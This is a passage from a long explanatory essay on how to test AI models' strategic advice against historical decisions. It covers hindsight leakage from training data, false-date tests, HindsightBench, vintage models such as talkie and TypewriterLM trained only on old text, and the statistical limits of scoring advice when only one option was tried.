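The estimate adds 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after the withdrawal, so its Shapley value is the average, 7.5. The withdrawal adds 40 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its value is 37.5. Together they account for the full rise of 45 points. The withdrawal is the leaked claim, so the explanation's leakage score is 37.5 out of 45, or 83 percent. With more than eight claims there are too many combinations to run, so the researchers approximate the values from a sample.

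Zhang and colleagues told a model to answer as if the date were 1 September 2018 and asked whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Its explanation contained seven claims. Three described events of that August, and four concerned a settlement with the regulator, including a fine of 20 million dollars. The settlement came on 29 September, but the model dated three of these four claims to late August, so a checker that relied on the model's dates would have missed most of the leak. The leakage score was 46 percent.

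The researchers also built TimeSPEC, a system that uses this check to produce predictions with less leakage. It searches for evidence from before the cutoff, drafts an answer, discards the leaked claims, and looks for replacements. Finally, it makes the prediction from the approved claims alone. On 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, the leakage score was between 0.8 and 1.8 percent with TimeSPEC, depending on the model, compared with 1.0 to 5.2 percent with a plain date instruction and no search.

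These low scores offer limited reassurance because the method checks only what the model writes. Li and colleagues found that a large advantage remained even when the explanations showed no leakage, as would be expected if most leakage is never written down. TimeSPEC's final step also uses a model whose training data includes the outcome.

One of TimeSPEC's successes shows how hard it is to rule out hindsight. The task was to rank five healthcare companies on 1 December 2019 by their returns over the next six months, a period in which Covid-19 sent the vaccine maker Moderna to the top. With only a date instruction, the model ranked all five correctly and cited the pandemic. TimeSPEC cited only facts from 2019, scored zero for leakage, and ranked Dexcom fourth instead of second. It still put Moderna first, citing the company's recovery during 2019. Zhang and colleagues think an analyst could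 legitimately have concluded this at the time. That may be true, but a model that remembered the pandemic would also put Moderna first and could easily find a reason from 2019.

### Giving false dates

Giving a model a false date tests whether the date itself changes its answer. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave today's date as the true date of the figures, such as 15 May 2005, and the other used the same figures but gave the date as 15 February 2030. In both versions, they told the model to use no knowledge of the world after May 2002, apart from the figures. A model that followed this instruction should answer both versions in much the same way.

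Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 answers to each version, and all three models they tested failed. The differences were largest around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, predicted lower growth when the figures for November 2008 carried their true date than when they were dated 2030. It also argued under the true date that the risk of recession outweighed that of inflation, but gave more weight to inflation under the 2030 date. The first argument was sensible, and a reader who saw it alone would have had no reason to suspect that the date had influenced it.

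A model can fail the test without using hindsight. Forecasters in November 2008 already knew that banks were collapsing, so a model may be using information from the time that it was told to ignore, rather than knowledge of what happened later. Models may also react to dates in arbitrary ways, although their answers mostly varied much less between different future dates than between true and false dates. A second version of the test let the models use everything up to the date of the figures. They still failed, and some of the leaks in this version were explicit. When asked for a forecast on 15 August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Passing the test would not have ruled out hindsight, since a model could use later information in both versions and happen to give similar answers.

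### HindsightBench

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, combines hidden and false dates in a single test. It consists of 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each with the figures as they stood at the time. From every snapshot, a model writes eight short hypotheses about the market and labels each with a direction, such as bearish for an expected fall. There are four versions of each prompt:

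| Version | What the model receives | What a comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Date shown | Figures, date and other context that points to the period | Against "date only": the effect of the context |
| Date only | Figures and date | Against "date hidden": the effect of the date itself |
| Date hidden | Figures alone | The baseline |
| Wrong date | Figures with a date 66 months off | Whether the answers follow the false date or the true figures |

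Jia measures how much more often a model is bearish in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm ones. When Qwen3.6-27B was given the figures without the date, it was bearish about 3.5 percentage points less often in the crisis months. When it was also given the date, it was bearish about 16 points more often in the crisis months. Adding the date therefore raised the difference by 19.3 points.

A stated date alone shifted the answers of all six models from 2026, by 14 to 33 points. It also shifted the answers of four of the five models from 2025, but none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect. Model size does not explain the difference, because the answers of a small 2026 model shifted and those of a much larger 2024 model did not. The cause could be a change in how companies train models or in the text they train them on, and the test can't separate the two.

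The wrong dates had a similar effect. For example, calm figures from March 2014 might be labeled September 2008. All six 2026 models tended to follow the false date, becoming more bearish when it fell in a crisis. The largest shift, 49.5 points, was in a 2025 model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the most affected models, at least 86 percent of the answers mentioned the false year. Jia also tested months after each model's knowledge ended, which the model should have no memory of. For those months, adding the date changed the share of bearish answers by about seven points at most.

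Hiding the date does not remove a model's knowledge of the outcome. When Jia asked models to date the figures, GPT-5.5 named the right year for every month before the end of 2024. Qwen3.6-27B did so for only 9 percent, but its answers changed greatly when it was given the date. For GPT-5.4-mini, the surrounding context had a larger effect (19.4 points) than the date (14.4). A tester who compared only the first and third versions would have seen the combined effect and probably attributed all of it to the date.

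These results can change with the model's configuration. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision, the date's effect fell from 19.3 to 5.6 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A tester therefore has to audit the exact configuration that will give the advice.

As with the November 2008 forecasts, the date effect may not come entirely from hindsight, because well-informed people in October 2008 were bearish too. Jia therefore describes the leak as knowledge of the period, which need not include the outcome. Knowledge of the period and knowledge of later events both weaken a test of advice, because either lets the model use facts that the tester did not put in the brief. But only knowledge of later events gives the model an unfair advantage over the people who made the decision.

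### Where a model's knowledge ends

Testers who want decisions that a model can't recall need to know when its knowledge ends. Companies often publish a knowledge cutoff, but Jia also measured each model's effective cutoff, the date at which its knowledge ends in practice. Jia gave the model only a date, asked for the outcome 20 times, and found the last month for which recall was above a low threshold.

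The effective cutoffs of the 12 models with usable results ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of these models also had an official cutoff. The effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five models, the same for one, and a month later for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest difference, with an official cutoff of January 2025 and an effective one of May 2024.

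A model's memory seems to be weaker for events close to its training cutoff. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on most economic series roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff. They suggest that the training data contain less about the final months, because books and academic papers appear long after the events they discuss.

A model that fails to recall an outcome may still have learned it, so the months after an early effective cutoff are not necessarily safe to test on. A cautious tester would take the later of the two dates for each model and add a margin. Using one date for all models is risky. A common cutoff of January 2025 would have been too early for five of Jia's models, which had knowledge of later months.

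### From economic forecasts to strategic advice

HindsightBench consists of economic hypotheses, and the false-date tests consist of forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. Jia repeated a shorter version of the false-date tests with government bonds and three models, and the date affected all three models. No one in these experiments asked a model what a government should do, so the size of the effects can't be carried over to strategy.

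The identification argument does apply to strategic advice. Lopez-Lira and colleagues propose checking, for any task, whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. It usually wouldn't change for copying names and reported numbers out of a document, but it would for judging what is important. Even "extract all risks mentioned in this 2007 earnings call" fails the check, because someone who knows about the crash of 2008 will notice different sentences. Almost every part of strategic advice fails it too.

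Leakage may therefore affect which risks the advice mentions, even if the advice never states the outcome. Crane and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa in which a language model read earnings calls from before the pandemic and listed the risks to each company. The model sometimes mentioned pandemics and even Covid, which is an obvious leak because the disease had not yet been named. A warning that "a pandemic could disrupt supply" is harder to judge, because a careful analyst could have written it in 2018.

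Advice to Kennedy could leak knowledge of the outcome in the same two ways. If a model warns him about 98 tactical nuclear warheads, anyone who checks when that number became known will catch the leak. But the model might instead dwell on the American missiles in Turkey, or insist that he assume the warheads have already reached Cuba. Kennedy's advisers discussed the missiles in Turkey, and McCone admitted he was unsure whether the warheads had arrived, so this advice would pass a date check. Its emphasis could still come from knowledge of how the crisis ended.

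Testers could adapt Jia's comparisons by replacing the share of bearish answers with the share of answers that mention a given risk. They would run the same brief many times with the date and names, and many times without. This is harder than with economic data, because a brief about the Soviet Union makes no sense with the date 2030, and the crisis is still recognisable without the names. There are also far fewer great-power crises than months of economic statistics, so an average over cases would be less reliable.

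A better comparison may be an invented crisis with the same structure and equally uncertain intelligence, such as the secret deployment of a different weapon in a different region. If a model often warns that short-range nuclear weapons may already be in Cuba, but almost never raises the equivalent danger in the invented case, hindsight is a likely explanation. If it raises the danger about equally often in both cases, the warning could well be ordinary caution.

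## Using models that cannot know the outcome

Instructions, masking and false dates are all ways to control knowledge that a model already has. A tester can avoid the problem by using a model that was never trained on the outcome. The tester can either pick decisions made after a current model's training data end or train a model only on text from before the decision.

### Decisions made after the cutoff

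With recent decisions, the tester can examine the same model that a government might consult. But it is hard to know which decisions are recent enough, because effective cutoffs differ from published ones. *cournot cold 4b* (2026), a small forecasting model built on Qwen3-4B, uses a release date instead. Qwen3-4B came out on 29 April 2025, so it excludes questions that had resolved before that day. The reason given is that anyone can check a release date, while a stated cutoff is "a vendor claim". The rule works best for models that people can download, since a company can keep changing a model that it runs on its own servers.

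A strict rule that allows only decisions made after a model's release leaves little time for their effects to appear. Suppose a model's training data end in January 2026, its maker releases it in June, and a tester starts work in December. The tester can choose only from the last six months of world politics, and those decisions have had between a few weeks and half a year to show their effects. If the maker then releases a successor in December, the rule disqualifies all these cases for the new model, and the tester has to find new ones.

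Strategic decisions often take longer than that to produce their results. A tester who graded advice on the Cuban missile crisis in the spring of 1963 would have known most of the visible outcome, but not about the tactical nuclear weapons, which were the strongest argument against an invasion. The tester would also have written a poor brief, because the minutes of the meeting were still secret. A set of recent cases will probably contain mostly decisions with quick, public results, such as air strikes and ultimatums, and few with slow results, such as rearmament programmes.

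An older model can be tested on more decisions. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, which leaves more than three years of decisions it can't have read about in training, but it is much less capable than the models a government would consider today.

Forecasting researchers can avoid the problem by asking models about events that haven't happened yet and scoring them once the outcomes are in. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) describes one such test, ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute. Outcomes can't leak into a test like this, but it measures forecasting rather than advice.

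### Building a model from old text

A vintage model can be tested on older decisions, including those whose consequences historians have studied for a century. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a model trained on modern text to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. They therefore keep all later text out of the training data.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across billions of tokens. In post-training, it learns to answer questions and follow instructions. Later knowledge can enter at either stage.

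Göttlich and his colleagues at Zurich built a family of vintage models called Ranke-4B, after the historian Leopold von Ranke. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of the three, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Amount of text | How it learned to converse |
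|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens | From texts written before each cutoff |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | From answers made of words in pre-1913 passages |
| talkie | 13 billion | End of 1930 | 260 billion tokens | From old manuals and reference books, then with help from Claude models |

The first job is to collect enough text. Levine and colleagues used books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law, and stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still in copyright in the United States. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library. Another 0.36 percent comes from records of debates in the British Parliament, which are probably the closest thing in the collection to arguments about strategy.

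Every document then needs a reliable date, and library catalogues often don't supply one. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the catalogue's date field. For a journal, this field may give the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as a text from before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from 1800 to 1918, reports that the date field flagged none of 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions. One library also classified works by literary period, which let in a translation of Proust from the late 1930s.

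Old text also has to be transcribed from page images. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on human and machine transcriptions of the same works. With the same amount of computing, models trained on the output of conventional transcription software reached only 30 percent of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, which can give a model the later knowledge it is meant to lack. The talkie team is therefore building its own transcription system.

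The next step is to search for anachronisms, such as web addresses, the stamps of modern libraries and words that did not exist yet. This is difficult because genuinely old texts can seem to contain anachronisms. Kocur found "Stalin" as a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 with repayments running to 1968, and an encyclopedia in which software had misread the year 1289 as 1989. A filter that deleted every text with a future date would also remove plans and predictions, which a model needs to read to give advice about the future.

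The last step is to teach the model to converse. Ordinary chat examples are full of modern knowledge, so Levine and colleagues wrote exercises from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the answers that were graded higher. Its average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They then trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

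The team acknowledges that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After such training, an earlier version of the model began answering in numbered lists like those on modern websites. The effect on strategic advice could be subtler. A judge trained on twentieth-century history might score cautious answers about war more highly, and talkie could then learn that caution without learning any later facts.

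Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each answer in TypewriterLM's exercises to contain only words from one pre-1913 passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote questions for many more answers, of which the researchers kept 287,860. Modern models helped choose which examples to keep but did not write the answers.

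### How ignorant the models are

Levine and colleagues tested talkie's ignorance by measuring how much later events surprised it. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the "On This Day" feature of the *New York Times* and calculated the probability that talkie gave to each text. Surprise is measured in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

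A byte is about one letter. If a model gives a 50-letter description a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, the surprise is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 bits per byte. A model that gave it a higher probability, 1 in 2⁵⁰, would score 1.0. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise around the cutoffs of the vintage models they plotted but stayed roughly flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model.

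The rise shows that the cutoff had an effect, but part of the rise may come from unfamiliar words. A model with a 1930 cutoff would assign a low probability to "astronaut" even if it had learned that people would reach the moon. Kocur's largest Polish model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for words that entered the language after 1918 than for words of the period, in otherwise matching sentences.

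Asking about the events directly is a more demanding test. Luo and colleagues did this for 1,744 of the events and used a modern model, Gemini, to judge the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer passed if it gave the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

| Model, after conversation training | Events before its cutoff: strict / relaxed | Events after its cutoff: strict / relaxed |
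|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger exercise set | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |

The figures for later events are low, but TypewriterLM also failed the strict test on nearly 94 percent of the events that it could legitimately have read about. The questions may therefore also have missed later facts that the model had learned. Luo and colleagues didn't include Ranke-4B in this test.

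A tester also can't learn much about a single event from an average over a thousand. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed three New Deal laws, two with the wrong year. It also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A tester therefore can't assume that talkie has no knowledge of the outcome in a case about Munich or Pearl Harbor.

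Talkie's answers about the future don't show whether text from after 1930 leaked into its training data. When asked whether a second world war was coming, it said no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It also warned of possible conflicts between Italy and Yugoslavia and between China and Japan, and Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. A well-read person in 1930 could have given the warning about China and Japan, but so could a model trained on a few leaked pages about the 1930s.

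Talkie also doesn't reliably answer as if the year were 1930. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports that before the model's release he asked it 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, and one reply named James Buchanan as the current president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. A brief for talkie would have to state the date and describe the world of that date, or the model might advise a government of 1931 as if it were in the 1860s.

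### What ignorance costs in ability

Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie to measure how much the old text affects talkie's performance. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computing, but was trained on text from the web. Talkie did worse on average across standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The team suspects that poor transcription and the different range of subjects in old text explain some of the remaining difference.

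The twin is small by current standards, so coming close to it is a modest achievement. Luo and colleagues compared several models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, where guessing scores 25 percent. Talkie scored 49.8 percent and TypewriterLM 36.1. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of talkie's parameters, scored 48.8, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 65.9.

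Part of that difference comes from the language of the test. When the researchers kept only scenes about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, Qwen3-4B led talkie by 15 points. When they had some of these scenes rewritten in the prose of around 1800, the lead shrank to less than 2 points, almost entirely because Qwen3-4B did worse. A fair test of a vintage model should therefore use a brief written in the language of the model's period.

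The brief would also have to be short. The model page *talkie 1930 13b base hf* gives a limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which covers both the brief and the answer. The minutes of one long meeting could exceed that.

Larger vintage models are possible. In April 2026, the talkie team was training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer, but there was still no sign of a release in early December. The team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than talkie but still years behind the models people now want to use as advisers.

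A leading model that gives excellent advice on the July crisis of 1914 may be drawing on its knowledge of the war that followed. TypewriterLM lacks that knowledge, but if its advice is terrible, it may simply be too weak to follow the brief, and its failure is almost no evidence of what a leading model would have advised with the same ignorance. The strategy scholar Teppo Felin also argues that models like TypewriterLM only repeat the beliefs of their time, a problem that making them larger may not fix.

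Good advice from a weak model would be more informative than bad advice. If a model that can't know the outcome recommends a sensible course for sensible reasons, the brief contained enough to reach that conclusion, and a more capable model should be able to reach it too. Good advice could also mean that the brief was too easy. Vintage models may help catch this before the real test. If talkie picks the option that looks best in hindsight from every brief about the 1930s, someone has probably written the answers into the briefs.

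### Models with a cutoff every year

No vintage model that can write advice has a cutoff near the Cuban missile crisis. Luo and colleagues mention a family with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, but its models have only 110 million parameters and are designed to analyse text, not write it. The latest version of Ranke-4B has a 1946 cutoff, so a brief for it would have to explain the hydrogen bomb, NATO and Fidel Castro as well as the missiles.

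Testers have more models to choose from for decisions made since 2000. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes conversational versions of ChronoGPT, a family of models with cutoffs at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. A tester studying the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 could use the version that ends in December 2002. Recent text is also much easier to find than text from 1913, and digital sources need no transcription.

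He and colleagues used more than 425,000 modern examples to teach the models to converse, after using GPT-4.1 to remove any that seemed to need knowledge from after 1999. To check for leaks of later knowledge, they had each version continue a list of American presidents. No version correctly named a president who took office after its cutoff. The versions also missed some presidents they could have read about, giving 67 right answers out of 83.

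ChronoGPT is even smaller than the vintage models, with about 1.5 billion parameters. An automatic judge comparing answers to general instructions preferred ChronoGPT's 1999 version to a small Qwen model only 12.6 percent of the time, and its 2024 version 16.8 percent of the time. The Qwen model was trained on about 31 times as much text.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Schwab and colleagues argue that such weakness is mostly a matter of scale. They present yearly models from 2013 to 2024 with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The largest 2024 model averaged 58.1 percent on seven tests of reasoning and language, compared with 48.9 for ChronoGPT and 69.2 for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. It came close to Gemma on everyday common sense but scored 54.4 to Gemma's 81.8 on easy school science. More text and computing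 help, but nobody has yet trained a yearly model close to the size of the leading models.

He and colleagues use their weak models to set a lower bound on how well a stronger model could do without hindsight. They had several models pick shares from news headlines and measured the return relative to risk. ChronoGPT scored 0.95, and a stronger model that may have known the outcomes scored 1.76. They conclude that at least 54 percent of the stronger model's result could have been achieved without hindsight. The remaining 46 percent combines the effects of hindsight and greater ability, which the comparison can't separate.

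### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have asked a vintage model what a real decision-maker should do. The nearest is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people talked with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted the model's views on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job. Afterwards, those who had talked with talkie thought less highly of the morals of a century ago. The study used short, structured tasks partly because talkie is less able to stay coherent in a long conversation, which is a serious handicap for an adviser.

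They also warn that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. Talkie and its twin also differ in the subjects and quality of their training text. Model families with several cutoffs allow a fairer comparison. A tester could give a brief dated July 1914 to the version of Ranke-4B whose training text ends in 1913 and to a later version of the same size, many times each, and count how often each version's advice includes a warning of a long war. If the later version's advice included one much more often, hindsight would be the most likely reason. The result would apply to a model with only 4 billion parameters, but it would directly measure how knowing the outcome changes strategic advice.

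## What the record can score when only one option was tried

Even with a fair brief and a model that has never read about the outcome, a tester may still be unable to grade the advice. If the model advises Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, the tester has no bombing results to examine, because Kennedy chose a blockade.

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. For a decision i and an option a, Yᵢ(a) is the outcome that would follow if the leader took that option. The decision of 20 October 1962 had at least four potential outcomes, Y(blockade), Y(air strike), Y(invasion) and Y(diplomacy). Only the outcome of the option the leader chose, Dᵢ, can be observed. The effect of choosing one option over another is the difference between their potential outcomes, so it can't be observed in any single case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental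 problem of causal inference.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test. The first is to assume that conditions stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off believes they have seen both outcomes because they assume nothing else in the room has changed. This is harder to assume of a crisis, since a second missile crisis in 1963 would have involved leaders who remembered the first. The second is to give up on the single case and compare averages over many cases, as a medical trial does. This requires many comparable decisions, which strategy seldom provides.

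The tester can look up the outcome of the adviser's recommendation, Aᵢ, only if it is the same as the actual decision, Dᵢ. Otherwise, Yᵢ(Aᵢ) is missing. But real advice rarely matches a decision exactly. McCone wanted a blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum, and the blockade that Kennedy chose ended with a secret trade over the missiles in Turkey. An adviser who said "blockade Cuba and concede nothing" would have agreed with Kennedy on 20 October but wouldn't deserve full credit for the settlement.

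The tester also has to decide what counts as success, preferably before looking at any advice. Pozniak and Sania point out that governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own political survival at the same time, so defining success is partly a political act.

### Agreement with the leader

The simplest score is the share of cases in which the adviser recommends what the leader did, but this is a poor way to grade advice. Similar comparisons are a reasonable way to find out whether a model acts like a person, and researchers already use them to study how models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with human participants in geopolitical simulations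 and finds that Gemini's and Claude's choices were closest to the humans', especially in the first round.

Suppose leaders made 100 decisions, each between two options, and succeeded in 60. Two advisers each agree with the leaders in 75 cases, so both get an agreement score of 75 percent. The first disagrees in 25 cases where the leaders failed and the other option would have worked, so its advice would have succeeded 85 times. The second disagrees in 25 cases where the leaders succeeded and the other option would have failed, so its advice would have succeeded only 35 times.

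An adviser that copied the leader every time would score 100 percent and succeed in 60 cases. To do better than the leader, an adviser must sometimes disagree, but this score counts every disagreement as an error. It also gives a model credit for remembering what the leader did.

Agreement would be a better measure if leaders nearly always chose well. Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, reject this assumption even for ordinary companies. They developed a model at the software company Intuit to advise businesses, but did not train it to imitate managers' past decisions because managers had acted under constraints and with incomplete information. Kennedy's advisers worked under similar conditions. A model that recommended an air strike would have agreed with Kennedy on 16 October but not four days later.

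### A range in place of a success rate

A tester can instead ask how often the adviser's recommendations would have succeeded. Suppose again that leaders succeeded in 60 of 100 two-option decisions, but that the adviser now agrees with them in 70 cases and disagrees in 30. Suppose also that the leaders succeeded in 49 of the 70 cases where the adviser agrees.

| | Cases | Leaders' successes | Adviser's successes |
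|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser agrees | 70 | 49 | 49 |
| Adviser departs | 30 | 11 | Unknown, from 0 to 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | From 49 to 79 |

The adviser's success rate is 49 percent if every untried option would have failed and 79 percent if every one would have worked. The leaders' 60 percent lies inside this range, so nobody can tell from the record whether the adviser is better or worse than they were. Even with 1,000 decisions in the same proportions, the range would still run from 49 to 79 percent, because the missing outcomes would increase along with the observed ones.

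The result of the option a leader chose doesn't show how the other option would have turned out, because in some situations every option fails and in others almost anything works. The adviser would score 68 percent only if we assumed that the untried option always had the opposite result, which would credit it with a success in each of the 19 cases where it disagreed with the leader and the leader failed. The leaders succeeded in 11 of the 30 cases where the adviser disagreed with them and in 49 of the 70 where it agreed. This could mean that the adviser spots bad decisions, or only that it disagrees in hard cases. To beat the leaders' overall success rate of 60 percent, its untried recommendations would have had to succeed in at least 12 of the 30 cases.

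*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses the same arithmetic, which statisticians call Manski bounds. It also shows how to narrow the range by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. This requires a measure of similarity between cases, and historians would struggle to agree on how similar the Cuban crisis was to, say, a dispute over Berlin.

Bail hearings show when such a range can be informative. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either demands cash bail or releases the person on a signed promise. In 943 of these cases, the judge did not see a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from that recommendation in 284 of them, about 30 percent, as in the invented example.

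But in 195 of these disagreements, the judge released someone from whom the algorithm would have demanded cash. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it fitted how the person would behave after an unconditional release, and in these cases they could observe that behavior. They lacked that information only for the other 89 disagreements, in which the judge demanded cash and the algorithm would not have. The data, which were interim results from a longer trial, were enough to show that the algorithm alone would have demanded cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

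For most strategic decisions, the option chosen affects how much the record can show about the alternative. If a government doesn't mobilise its army and no attack comes, mobilising was unnecessary. If it mobilises and no attack comes, the mobilisation may have prevented one or wasted money.

Better statistics can't make up for not knowing how untried options would have turned out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government whose choices have visible results and an opposition whose proposals nobody tries. If both simply recommend what they think best, no amount of data can reveal whether following the opposition would have been better. Babichenko does find a scoring test that identifies the better-informed side when both choose at the same time and care only about winning the test. But if there are two options, any such test leads the government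 to make decisions that achieve at most half of the possible benefit. Kennedy was not competing with a language model on such a test, so a backtest of his decisions can't show whether the model's advice would have been better.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when doctors' expectations determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns neurological prognosis, uses ordinary scores for cases where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses about the missing outcomes for the rest. A tester of strategic advice could do the same for the 30 departures, as long as the guesses stay in a separate column.

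### Estimating a new adviser from old choices

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new way of choosing would have performed from records of choices that somebody made in another way. Website owners use it to judge a new recommendation system before switching it on. The basic formula, in the inverse-probability form that Khan and colleagues use, is:

estimated success rate = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ × q(Dᵢ | Xᵢ) ÷ p(Dᵢ | Xᵢ)

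Here n is the number of cases and Xᵢ is the situation in case i. Yᵢ is 1 if the choice succeeded and 0 if it failed. The term p is the probability that the original decision-maker would choose the recorded option in that situation, and q is the probability that the adviser would recommend it. Dividing by p gives rare choices extra weight, because each one represents all the similar cases in which the decision-maker chose something else.

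Suppose officials handled 100 similar fisheries disputes, offering talks with probability 0.8 and sending a patrol boat with probability 0.2. They sent the boat 20 times, and it worked 12 of those times. A new adviser would always send the boat. The 80 disputes with talks get a weight of zero, and each of the 20 with a boat gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The adviser's estimated success rate is therefore (12 × 5) ÷ 100, or 60 percent.

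The formula requires that the tester know p and that p be above zero for every option the adviser might recommend. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) calls the second condition "support" and shows that the estimate is right on average when it holds. A website can meet both conditions by picking options at random and recording the probabilities it used.

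Nobody knows how likely Kennedy was to choose a blockade on 20 October. He made the decision once, and there are no records of hundreds of similar missile crises from which to estimate the probability. For some options, the probability may have been zero. Nobody pressed for an invasion as an opening move that day, and if Kennedy would never have ordered one, the formula cannot score an adviser who recommends it.

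Even a known probability would be of little use for a single case. If Kennedy had tossed a fair coin between a blockade and an air strike, an adviser who recommended the blockade would score 1 for its success, divided by its 0.5 probability of being chosen, which gives a success rate of 200 percent. An adviser who recommended the air strike would get zero, however well a strike would have gone. These numbers are right on average over many repetitions of the same crisis, but the crisis happened only once. A few more cases may not be enough, since *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that even choosing at random with equal probabilities often produces extremely high or low estimates when the sample is small.

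Pooling many crises creates another problem, because leaders act on information that nobody writes down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns of this for judges, who may see information missing from the data. If a president orders air strikes only after hearing privately that the other side will back down, strikes will look safer in the record than they are.

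Bail researchers can partly get around the missing outcomes of untried options. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that use the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have detained, so the record contains both choices for similar people. Crises aren't randomly assigned to presidents, so the same comparison isn't available for their decisions.

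Ben Shoham and colleagues could apply a more elaborate version of the method to business advice because they had records from many companies. They sorted decisions into 60 kinds of action, estimated how likely each company was to take each one, and compared later growth in gross profit. They dropped the kinds with too few cases, which left 49. No company had acted on the new advice itself, so they assigned each piece the average effect of its kind of action.

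By this measure, their model's advice raised growth by 0.0228, compared with 0.0104 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best commercial model in the test. They present the figures as a way to rank advisers, not as evidence of real profits. The approach might also work for decisions that governments make often, such as how to respond to fishing boats in disputed waters, but not for the choice between a blockade and an air strike in 1962.

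### Forecasts about the option taken

Pozniak and Sania recommend that a scoring scheme state what testers can check directly, what experts must judge and what nobody can resolve. Nobody can resolve whether an air strike on Cuba would have succeeded, but an adviser who recommended one also made many other claims, some of which a tester can check.

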